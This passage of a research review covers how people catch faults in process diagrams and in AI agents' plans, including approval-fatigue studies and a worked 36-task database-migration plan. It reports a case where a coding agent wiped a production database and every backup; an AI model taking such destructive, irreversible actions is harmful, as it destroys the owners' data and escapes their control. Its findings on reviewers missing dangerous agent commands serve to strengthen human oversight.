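| Unnecessary crossing of lines | 3 | 17% |

The larger diagram contained nine of the ten faults with ordinary AND and XOR connectors, and the smaller one contained both faults with the less familiar event-based connector. This distribution accounts for much of the difference between the two.

The good results with AND and XOR connectors are of limited use to a company because software can find most such faults. Participants found 65% of the semantic problems, where the diagram doesn't match the intended process. But five of these seven problems were irrelevant tasks, such as "go for a smoke", which a reader can spot without following the arcs. The other two were that a customer might have to pay more than once and that the names of two departments were swapped. At most four of the twelve participants noticed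 each of these. The double payment is more worrying because it resembles the fault in the claims diagram, where every task looks sensible but the paths connect them incorrectly.

Missing a crossed line is less serious. Some participants had seen the crossings and didn't mind them, and one argued that a particular crossing was unavoidable.

Detection rates may be even lower in everyday reviews. The participants knew they were supposed to find problems, while someone who receives a diagram for approval may expect it to be right. Haisjackl and colleagues also couldn't test whether participants would notice missing tasks, because the participants were not experts in either business and could not have known what was missing.

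### False alarms and misunderstandings

The participants also reported many problems that did not exist. The paper gives a total of 42 for each diagram, although its breakdown for the larger one adds up to only 33. In the smaller diagram, nearly two in five reported problems were false alarms.

All the false alarms about syntax came from gaps in participants' knowledge of BPMN. One participant wrongly insisted that at least two tasks must follow an event that sends a message. These false alarms take up time, because somebody has to look up the rule and explain it, but they rarely do lasting damage.

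Ignorance of the business can do more harm. One participant took the stray task "check stock market news" seriously and concluded that the whole diagram was about trading stocks. She then criticized the tasks that dealt with materials, even though they were correct. Others thought ordering displays for a trade fair booth was pointless because they didn't realize the company would use them to advertise the product.

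Some participants wanted to fix a symptom of an error but missed the error itself. In the muesli diagram, an event-based connector led to a task labeled "muesli received", although the notation requires an event there. Three people wanted the label changed to "receive muesli". That would have given the label the recommended form but left the wrong symbol in place.

So a reviewer needs to know both the notation and the business, and few people know both well. A practical solution is for somebody trained in the notation to explain what the diagram allows, one path at a time, while somebody from the department says whether each path is right. Haisjackl and colleagues suggest a written description of the process as another way to prevent misunderstandings. They left one out of their own study because participants would have just compared the text with the diagram line by line.

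### How reviewers go through a diagram

The twelve participants approached the task in three ways. Most first got an overview by reading the department names or skimming the whole diagram, and then followed the arcs from the start. Seven did this with the smaller diagram and nine with the larger. Three began the smaller diagram without an overview, but two of them got one first for the larger diagram. The other two participants used a mental checklist, such as labels, then crossings, then loops, and went over the diagram again for each item.

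The study is too small to show which approach works best, and results varied widely even among people who used the same one. Of the nine people who began the larger diagram with an overview, eight found between 13 and 18 of the 25 problems, and the ninth found 22 or 23.

People found little new after their first full pass. Only two of the seven who used the overview method on the smaller diagram found anything new afterward, and only one person did on the larger diagram. Several didn't attempt a second pass. Asking a reviewer to look again may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer has something different to look for. One participant who worked from a checklist searched specifically for crossings and found all three, while nine of the other eleven never mentioned a crossing.

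Using several reviewers should help more. Participants found the double payment and the swapped departments in 7 of 24 chances, or 29%. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of noticing such a fault, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 64% with three reviewers and 82% with five. People tend to overlook the same things, so the real figures are probably lower. A company can make the reviewers' misses more independent by giving each reviewer a different job. One might follow the money through the diagram, another check who does each task, and a third go around every loop twice.

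### Scores that depend on the questions

A company can test how well its reviewers read diagrams, but the result depends heavily on which questions it asks. Melcher and Seese demonstrated this with a five-task diagram, small enough that they could ask all 45 possible questions about it. They divided the questions between two groups of nine students.

| Relation | Possible questions | Correct answers |
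|---|---|---|
| Order | 20 | 48% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 88% |
| Exclusiveness | 10 | 90% |
| Repetition | 5 | 93% |

Order was by far the hardest relation here, while Figl and Laue's students had found it the easiest. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. In the five-task diagram, task A always came first, but each of the other tasks could be skipped. The official answer to the four questions about whether A ends before one of them starts was therefore "in some runs". Nobody got any of the four right, and eight of the nine students answered "in every run" each time. These students may have understood the diagram perfectly and taken the question to mean "whenever both tasks run". Counting their answers as correct would raise the average for order from 48% to 66%.

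Other researchers found a similar effect when they partly repeated a published experiment. They asked about the same relations in two different wordings, and the number of correct answers differed significantly. They concluded that some wrong answers came from people who had misunderstood the question rather than the diagram.

Melcher and Seese also calculated how asking fewer questions would have affected the results. They computed the same nine students' average score on every possible subset of the 20 questions about order.

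| Questions asked about order | Average score | Standard deviation between selections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 33 points |
| 5 | 48% | 13 points |
| 10 | 48% | 7 points |
| 15 | 48% | 4 points |

Two experimenters who each asked five questions could easily have reported 35% and 61% for the same people and the same diagram. This casts some doubt on all the experiments that asked six to nine questions about each diagram, especially on their comparisons between diagrams.

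The researchers recommend testing all four relations, choosing the questions at random, and asking a large enough share of the possible ones. The last recommendation would be impractical for large diagrams, since 10% of the possible questions is 12 for the claims diagram but more than 120 for a diagram with 25 tasks. But the error from random selection depends mostly on how many questions are asked and very little on how many exist. If questions vary in difficulty as much as those about order did, the error from selecting 12 at random has a standard deviation of about 9 points for the claims diagram and 10 for the larger one.

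### A short test for reviewers

The following procedure applies these lessons to a review. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List the tasks and the possible pairs. The claims diagram has eight tasks, which give 56 ordered pairs for questions about order, 28 pairs each for concurrency and exclusiveness, and eight single tasks for repetition.
2. Draw questions at random from each relation separately. If somebody drew six questions from all 120 at once, about two thirds of the resulting tests would contain no question about repetition, and readers often go wrong with loops.
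3. Add a question for each rule that the process must follow. The rule that the company checks the policy before it pays is an obvious choice, but two random draws from the questions about order would include that pair of tasks only 7% of the time.
4. Give every question the same three answers, "none", "some" and "all", plus "I don't know". For questions about order, ask only about cases in which both tasks happen, which avoids the misunderstanding in the five-task experiment.
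5. Ask a colleague to answer the questions first. If the colleague disagrees with the answer key, reword the question or correct the key.
6. Let the reviewer see the diagram throughout, and don't set a tight time limit.

These six questions about the claims diagram have the right form. They concern claims that the company has closed.

| Relation | Tasks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | E, F | Of the claims that the company pays, in how many does it finish checking the policy before it pays? | All |
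| Order | D, C | Of the claims for which it both inspects the parcel and requests papers, in how many does the inspection come first? | None |
| Concurrency | D, E | In how many claims could one employee inspect the parcel while another checks the policy? | All |
| Exclusiveness | C, D | In how many claims does the company both request papers and inspect the parcel? | Some |
| Exclusiveness | F, G | In how many claims does the company both pay and refuse? | None |
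| Repetition | B | In how many claims does the company check the papers more than once? | Some |

Each answer is correct twice, so a reviewer can't do well by always choosing the same one. A random draw won't always be so balanced, and you can draw again if nearly all the correct answers are the same.

### Correcting for guesses

A reviewer who guesses will get some answers right. The usual correction subtracts the number of lucky guesses one would expect, where k is the number of possible answers (not counting "I don't know"):

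```
corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)
```

With three possible answers, a guess is wrong twice as often as it is right. Two wrong answers therefore suggest one lucky guess, so the corrected score subtracts half a point for each wrong answer. A reviewer with four right answers and two wrong ones scores 3, but would have scored 4 by choosing "I don't know" instead of the two wrong answers. Reviewers should know this rule beforehand, so that they have a reason to admit uncertainty.

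The correction makes a big difference when there are only two possible answers. Figl and Laue's students judged 70% of the statements about exclusiveness correctly. If none of them had chosen "I don't know", the corrected figure would be 40%. But if everybody answers every question, the correction doesn't change anyone's rank.

The correction for guessing also assumes that people who don't know the answer pick one at random. Readers who overlook a loop instead choose the same wrong answer with confidence, as 76% did on one of Figl and Laue's questions, so the correction subtracts points for lucky guesses they didn't make. This hardly matters when testing a reviewer who is about to approve a process, because a confident mistake is at least as bad as a guess.

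Six questions are enough to identify somebody who can't read the diagram, but not to rank people who can. If the pass mark is five right answers, somebody who guesses every time will pass about 2% of the time, compared with 11% if the questions had only two possible answers. A reader with a 90% chance of getting each question right will pass 89% of the time, and one with an 80% chance will pass 66%. A reviewer who narrowly fails should get a second set of questions. A reviewer who gives a wrong answer about a rule that the process must follow should go through that part of the diagram with somebody before approving anything, whatever the total score.

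### Testing whether reviewers notice faults

People who know the business can answer some questions without reading the diagram. A claims manager knows that the company always checks the policy before it pays, and will answer "all" to the first question even if the diagram is wrong.

An altered copy can reveal this. If AND1 and AND2 become XOR connectors, the correct answer to the first question changes to "some" and the answer to the third changes to "none". The other four answers stay the same. A reviewer who still answers "all" to both is relying on knowledge of the company instead of reading the diagram, and would probably have approved the faulty version. The organizer should tell reviewers in advance that some copies contain deliberate changes, and collect those copies afterward so nobody uses them.

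To check whether a reviewer would notice a missing task, which the questions and the altered copy don't test, the organizer can ask people from the department to list the steps from memory before they see the diagram, and then compare their lists with it. After seeing the diagram, they are more likely to accept its list of tasks as complete.

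## How well people review the plans of AI agents

An AI agent writes a plan partly to guide its own work, and the person who has to approve the plan usually gets a written list instead of a diagram. Experiments on how well people review such plans are recent and mostly small. Few of them measured how many planted faults the reviewers caught, as Haisjackl and colleagues did with business diagrams.

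### What the reviewer sees

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the plan mode of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the relevant code without changing it, then writes a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer approves the plan or asks for changes in the chat, and some tools also let the developer edit it directly. The plan is usually a single text document, though GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro divide it into a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks, which the developer reviews one after another.

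Agents for other kinds of work also tend to use lists. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a research system whose agent uses a web browser. The system shows the steps in an editor, and the agent starts once the user has accepted them. In *Cocoa*, Feng, August and colleagues (2024) put the steps into a document that a scientist and an agent work on together. GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research show their plans in a chat, according to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* by He, Kim and colleagues (2026). Their own prototype instead draws the plan as an editable task graph.

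A list leaves out most of what the arcs in a task graph show. Suppose an agent lists three steps for a parcel claim: inspect the parcel, check the policy, decide the claim. A reader could take the numbering to mean that the inspection has to come before the policy check, although the agent could do both at once. The list would also look the same if the agent decided the claim without using the result of the policy check.

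The makers of these products don't seem to publish how many steps a typical plan has. *PersonalPlan* (2026) describes 3,043 plans that a language model generated for people learning to program. They average between 9.5 and 12 steps, depending on the type of request, and steps rarely have more than two incoming arcs. But 93% of the plans for reviewing code contain a loop, so a reviewer can't assume an agent's plan has no loops. Plans for large coding jobs can be much longer. Felder and colleagues interviewed one developer who had struggled with hundreds of lines in a terminal.

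Many agents also ask for permission before individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys these requests and finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes give the user much more information.

### Six plans, three of them flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on plan review. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analyzed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Each person received six everyday tasks, such as booking flights or repaying a credit card. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written a plan as a numbered list with up to three levels. Three of the plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct result.

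About half of the participants could edit the plans. The table gives the answers of the 127 who could not. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when it carried out the original plan without human involvement.

| Task | Lines in plan | Fault | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 15 | Both trades are in one main step | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 13 | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 78% |
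| Book a television repair | 18 | Unnecessary last step | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 12 | None | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | 16 | None | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 13 | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart.

Part of the reason may be that the fault in the currency plan is hard to see without remembering how this agent works. The plan is flawed only because the agent carries out one action per main step, so it makes the first trade and skips the second. A tutorial had explained that rule, but the plan looks complete to anyone who forgot it, because it mentions both trades. The participants had the same difficulty as people who misjudged BPMN diagrams because those people didn't know the notation well enough.

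The researchers' scoring is also debatable. They counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent usually succeeded with it. They counted trusting the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always chose the wrong itinerary. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 84% of the participants trusted it and it never worked without editing.

Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Of the 121 participants who could edit them, 104 changed at least one. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. The average grade of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but the average grades of the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent's success rate rose from 0% to about 12% for the currency trades and fell from 92% to about 78% for the alarms. If an agent's plans were mostly correct, its reviewers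 would have even fewer faults to fix than in this study and more chances to introduce new ones.

People who could edit the plans also found the work more demanding and were less confident in the plans. Confidence correlated only weakly with plan quality (0.137).

He, Demartini and Gadiraju suspect that participants trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. All six were neatly organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The experiment didn't test this explanation, which would have required comparing a plan with a less tidy version of it. But a study of people checking an agent's finished work, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps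 had seemed reasonable.

### Developers and coding plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people, nearly all of them software developers. Six skimmed AI agents' plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply accepted them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One read at most a page before accepting a plan, and later found that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour.

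Careful reading would not have caught every fault. One plan depended on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was documented only in another team's wiki. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the plan, so limiting the plan's size wouldn't help.

Felder and colleagues then built a tool, Waypoint, that makes plans easier to review. It lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, highlights the main decisions, gives every phase a test, and hides coding details until the reader asks for them. Sixteen participants, most of them developers, planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan.

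Reviewing and revising a plan took longer with Waypoint. The researchers planted no faults, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the extra time prevented. It's also unclear whether people were readier to accept the plan because they understood it better or because they found the document more convincing.

Companies have published some approval rates. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Felder and colleagues cite a study of HULA, another coding agent, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. We can't tell from these rates how accurately people review plans without knowing how many of the plans were faulty. A user may also reject a sound plan after thinking of a better idea. Still, Claude Code's users are evidently reading at least some of its plans, since they reject 39% of them.

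He, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on plans drawn as graphs. Thirteen employees of a research laboratory received eight questions, each with a task graph for answering it that could contain errors. They had to correct the graph, run it and give the final answer. Ten preferred to inspect the graph thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their corrections. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired they began to accept any output that looked plausible.

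Half of the time, participants also had more advanced tools, which could merge or split steps automatically or have the AI rewrite a selected part of the graph. These tools saved effort, but the plans participants corrected with only the basic tools were slightly better. Making the work easier did not make the results more accurate for process diagrams either.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to carry out individual actions. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether users notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more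 requests.

The decline is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working with their own files, they would still miss more than half.

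Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 agent users said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because users had switched off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

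Plans may be less affected, because an agent usually presents its plan once, before it starts. That could help explain why users reject plans much more often than individual actions. But the habit can spread to plans, as it did for one developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues, who said that constant confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter" instead of discussing the plan. If an agent submitted a revised plan every few minutes, users would probably approve those without discussion too.

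### When checking seems not worth the effort

People also skip checks deliberately. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI said in interviews that they checked its work less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when it had done well before. Some developers in the Waypoint interviews had accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the finished code. One participant in the experiment with six plans called them "far, far too detailed" and saw no need for them as long as the agent did the job.

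Waiting for the finished code makes sense only if people can find the faults then. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. An agent wrote six short pieces of code for each participant. Two of the six contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer time includes the repair. So a reviewer who approves a plan without reviewing it carefully, intending to check the code later, will probably miss many of the faults and not realize it.

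Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one of the two defects they were given and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. These ratings are useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, because people who generally rated their checking highly did not check more than others.

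Programming skill also mattered, with Python beginners resolving 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers' training predicts how well they review better than their familiarity with the tools does.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had failed the tests in the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

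### Long plans, graphs and lists

Apparently nobody has tested whether people review a long agent plan worse than a short one, or whether they review a graph better than a list of the same steps. Any size limit for an agent's plan therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

The six plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju ranged only from 12 to 18 lines. The longest was flawed, and more people trusted it than either of the other two flawed plans, but its fault was an unnecessary step, which is easy to excuse. Each of the three flawed plans had a different fault, so the results can't separate the effect of length on trust from the effect of the fault.

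The closest comparison of a graph with text comes from the second of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They showed 12 people Magentic-UI's answers to web research questions, each with a summary of how the agent had found the answer. The summary was a flowchart of the main actions, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. Each format was used for three answers, two of them wrong.

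| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Time per wrong answer | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 427 seconds | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% (12 of 23) | 294 seconds | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 542 seconds | 100% |

Participants did worst with the flowchart, but this doesn't show that graphs are bad for reviewing plans. Each format was used for different questions, and the wrong answers shown with the flowchart may have been the hardest to spot. The participants were also checking finished work, and the researchers point out that an overview of the process can hide errors in how the agent carried out a step. Someone reviewing a plan before the agent starts has no such errors to find and has to judge the steps and their order, which a flowchart shows.

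In the third study, 12 other people checked answers with either the agent's ordinary log or the log plus a checklist linked to it. Accuracy was similar (73% with the ordinary log, 77% with the checklist). But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the checklist. The green check marks may have reassured them, even though some were wrong.

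In other experiments, graphs did better on some tasks. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) had 125 people check a language model's solutions to math problems. They performed better with interactive formats than with plain text, and preferred the interactive graph. They took 57.9 seconds with the graph, 60 seconds with interactive text and 64.7 seconds with plain text, so most of the time saved seems to come from the interactivity rather than the graph. *Beyond One Output* (2026) compares a graph with a list for examining many outputs of a language model at once. People judged the diversity of the outputs more accurately with the graph, but did better with the list on the two other tasks.

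A graph of an agent's plan should help most with questions about which steps depend on which, since a list often doesn't show this. Researchers could easily test this directly by planting the same fault, such as a payment that doesn't wait for the policy check, in a 10-step plan and a 40-step plan. They could then show each plan to some people as a graph and to others as a list.

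## Setting a review limit for an AI agent's task graph

Without a direct test of how a plan's size affects its review, a limit for an agent's task graph has to come from older research on process diagrams. The findings need some conversion because those studies counted connectors, which task graphs don't show.

### Counting the connectors that a task graph leaves out

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database to a new server, and the agent's plan contains this fragment:

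```
test website -> switch live programs -> watch for errors
test billing -> switch live programs -> handle communication
test reports -> switch live programs
```

"Switch live programs" has to wait for all three tests, so a BPMN version needs an AND-join of degree 4 before it (three arcs in, one out). Both later tasks follow it, so it also needs an AND-split of degree 3 after it. *Maximal Structuring of Acyclic Process Models* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2011) uses a similar rule to turn a Petri net, a more mathematical notation, into a process diagram.

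A plain dependency graph has no loops, and all its hidden connectors are ANDs, so readers can't repeat the mistake they made with model L.

This holds only if the software treats several incoming arcs as an AND-join. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions joins that fire too early in Flowise, a visual tool for building agents. With that fault, the live programs could switch after only the first test. People trained in BPMN may also misread the fragment, because in BPMN a task with three incoming arcs and no connector starts three times. And if a language model chooses the next arc at run time, the graph contains XORs after all, and perhaps loops.

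To count the elements of a plain dependency graph:

1. Ignore arcs that don't affect the order. If A leads to B and B to C, an extra arc from A to C may show that C uses A's output, but C had to wait for A anyway.
2. Add an AND-join for each task with several predecessors and an AND-split for each task with several successors.
3. Add a start and an end. If several tasks have no predecessor, add a split after the start, and if several have no successor, add a join before the end.
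4. Where every task in one group leads to every task in the next, count one join and one split between the groups.

Step 4 can change the element count considerably. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) tests agents on graphs of eight operations. One of these graphs has two layers of four, and each operation in the second layer depends on all four in the first. Steps 1 to 3 give 20 elements for that graph, and step 4 reduces the number to 14.

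Limits from EPC studies count events as well as tasks and connectors. In the sample of Mendling and colleagues, 50 elements correspond to about 25 tasks and connectors, so a limit of 50 elements becomes about 25 when applied to the tasks and hidden connectors in a task graph. The stricter limit of 31 elements becomes about 15. The limit of about 30 elements suggested earlier for BPMN needs no such correction, but the number of tasks it allows depends on how they are connected. The 30 elements can include 28 tasks in a plain chain, but only about 9 if nearly every task has several predecessors and several successors.

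The converted limits may be too strict for reading, because task graphs lack symbols that readers of process diagrams have to decode. They may also be too loose for approving a plan, which requires more than reading it.

### Which rules carry over

| Limit or rule | Measured on | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 (or 31) elements | Formal errors in EPCs | As a rough guide, after conversion | A plain dependency graph can't deadlock, so many of those errors can't occur |
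| Size classes from 31 to 65 elements | Readers' efficiency | Partly | Concerns readers, but mixes accuracy with speed |
| Few arcs per connector | Scores on 12 diagrams | Partly | The reader still has to check each predecessor, but never the connector type |
| One start and one end | Formal errors | Yes, for pages | A part with one entry and one exit can become a single step |
| Matched blocks | Formal errors; eight processes drawn both ways | For grouping only | There is no deadlock to prevent, and forced nesting can add waiting time |
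| No ORs; limits on control-flow complexity | Formal errors; difficulty ratings | No | All connectors are ANDs |
| Short distance between related tasks | Answers and ratings of 199 students | Probably | Readers still have to work out order across blocks |
| Verb-object labels | Ratings by 29 students | Yes | Labels are ordinary language in both |
| Related tasks on one page | 200 readers of BPMN; 46 readers of fragments | Probably | Switching pages is a burden whatever the connectors |

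None of the tests these limits are based on included questions about whether a step was missing, harmful or unnecessary, which is most of what a reviewer of an agent's plan has to judge.

### A plan with 36 tasks

This is the agent's whole (invented) plan for the database. The numbers after each arrow are the task's predecessors.

```
 1 list tables
 2 measure table sizes                  <- 1
 3 find programs that use the database  <- 1
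 4 find personal data                   <- 1
 5 find duplicate customers             <- 1
 6 write migration plan                 <- 2, 3, 4, 5
 7 create new server                    <- 6
 8 create tables                        <- 7
 9 create user accounts                 <- 7
10 create indexes                       <- 8
11 grant access rights                  <- 8, 9
12 test empty database                  <- 10, 11
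13 back up old database                 <- 6
14 test backup                          <- 13
15 merge duplicate customers            <- 14
16 correct addresses                    <- 14
17 process inactive customers           <- 14
18 check cleaned data                   <- 15, 16, 17
19 block changes to old database        <- 12, 18
20 copy customers                       <- 19
21 copy orders                          <- 19
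22 copy payments                        <- 19
23 copy messages                        <- 19
24 compare old and new data             <- 20, 21, 22, 23
25 connect test programs                <- 24
26 test website                         <- 25
27 test billing                         <- 25
28 test reports                         <- 25
29 switch live programs                 <- 26, 27, 28
30 watch for errors                     <- 29
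31 handle communication                 <- 29
32 write switch report                  <- 30, 31
33 revoke old passwords                 <- 32
34 clean up old server                  <- 33
35 delete old backups                   <- 33
36 write final report                   <- 34, 35
```

Nine tasks have several predecessors and nine have several successors (tasks 6, 19 and 29 have both), so the graph contains 18 hidden connectors. The 36 tasks and 18 connectors make 54 elements, or 56 with a start and an end. Even 54 is more than twice the 25 that correspond to an EPC of 50 elements. With half a connector per task, the converted limits allow about 17 to 19 tasks on a page.

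Tasks 6 and 19 have the most arcs, with six each, followed by 24 and 29 with five each. They don't need to be divided. The four tasks after 19 all copy something, so a reader can take them in together. But a task with many predecessors is a good place to look for a missing arc. If the arc from 22 to 24 were missing, the agent would compare the two databases without waiting for the payments.

To find blocks, look for tasks that lie on every path from start to end. Here they are 1, 6, 19, 24, 25, 29, 32, 33 and 36. The graph can be cut between any two neighbors in this list, and between 6 and 19 it consists of two separate branches. Grouping by purpose then gives six steps:

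```
survey old database -> build new database -> copy data
survey old database -> clean old data (!) -> copy data
copy data -> switch to new database (!!) -> retire old database (!!)
```

Each exclamation mark stands for a task inside the step that the company may be unable to undo.

| Step | Tasks | Elements on its page | Marked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey old database | 1–6 | 10 | |
| Build new database | 7–12 | 12 | |
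| Clean old data | 13–18 | 10 | 17 |
| Copy data | 19–24 | 10 | |
| Switch to new database | 25–32 | 14 | 29, 31 |
| Retire old database | 33–36 | 8 | 34, 35 |

The top page has 10 elements, bringing the total across all seven pages to 74, compared with 56 before. In return, a reader who remembers which step each task belongs to can use the top page alone to tell the order of any two tasks in different steps, which covers 536 of the 630 possible pairs.

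"Build new database" can't be nested completely, because granting access rights has to wait for both the tables and the user accounts, while creating indexes has to wait only for the tables. Whenever four tasks in a plain dependency graph are related in this way, no arrangement of matched blocks allows exactly the same task orders. The parcel that the company could repack before deciding the claim was another case. Polyvyanyy and colleagues nest everything around and inside such a tangle and leave only the tangle itself unchanged. Here the tangle fits on a page of 12 elements, small enough to leave as it is.

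### Labels and tasks that can't be undone

Three of the labels are too vague to approve.

| Task | Agent's label | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Process inactive customers | Delete customers inactive for seven years |
| 31 | Handle communication | Email all customers |
| 34 | Clean up old server | Delete old database |

To find the right wording for a task's label, the reviewer can have the agent list the commands it intends to run for that task. Someone who understands those commands should confirm that the label fits.

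All three are hard to undo, as are tasks 29 and 35. Nobody can recall an email. Once customers have placed orders in the new database, switching back would lose those orders unless somebody copied them across. The company could restore the inactive customers, or most of the old database, from the backup, but only until task 35 deletes the backup. The plan allows tasks 34 and 35 to run at the same time, after which the new database is the only copy. A mark should therefore include how long the company can reverse the task and what it needs to do so.

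Chen and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent in the code editor Cursor was trying to fix a configuration error when it wiped a company's production database and every backup within seconds. The agent had more access than it needed, and no step required a person to confirm the deletion. The company recovered its data only from an internal snapshot that the agent had no information about.

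The top page should list the marked tasks by name, since a reviewer can easily approve "retire old database" without much thought, even with an exclamation mark on it. Adding approval steps before tasks 29 and 33 is also sensible, because the agent then has to stop there and the reviewer can decide about the deletions after seeing whether the switch worked. *Agentproof* (2026) describes software that can check, before the agent runs, whether a graph has an approval step before every use of a sensitive tool.

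### Faults that the shape doesn't show

In the database plan, tasks 15, 16 and 17 all change the customer table and can run at the same time. If each one loads the whole table, edits its own copy and saves it, the last to finish will erase the changes made by the other two. This can happen even though the arcs look reasonable. Running the three tasks one after another would fix the problem and remove two hidden connectors.

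Faults like this are common in agent software. Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks for building agents and classified 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these faults, such as a loop without an exit, were visible in the graph's shape. The rest depended on what the steps did, for example how the software combined two results saved in the same place. Developers had built these workflows, so the proportions may differ for plans that agents write themselves.

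Their checking tool found 84% of the faults in a test set of 135 faulty workflows and raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired versions. Language models given the same job found 77% to 88% of the faults but wrongly flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired versions. A reviewer who gets that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

Software can at least narrow down what a person has to check. In the database plan, 59 pairs of tasks can run at the same time. In 36 of them, one task builds the new database while the other cleans the old one. For each of the remaining 23 pairs, somebody should check whether both tasks change the same data.

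A plan can be technically sound and still have problems. Task 19 blocks changes to the old database, so customers can't place orders until task 29, after all the copying and testing. That may stop sales for an hour or for several days. Only someone who knows the business can judge whether the interruption is acceptable, and it appears nowhere in the plan.

Drawing the graph helps reviewers find some faults much more than others. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged whether an agent had completed tasks correctly. Every run contained an error, and in half the sessions participants could also open a graph of what the agent had done. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

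| Error | Caught without graph | Caught with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No branch for saving non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Made-up location accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Existing reviews read but not used to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The last error is a missing dependency. The agent carried out both steps but didn't use the first step's result in the second, and most people overlooked the missing arc. The numbers are tiny, and participants were reviewing finished work, not a plan. How they used the graph also seems to have mattered. They caught the error in 11 of the 13 sessions in which they checked the output, the graph and other sources against each other, but in only 4 of the 8 in which they looked at the output and the graph separately. A reviewer should therefore have the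 original request next to the plan.

### Other ways to measure an agent's graph

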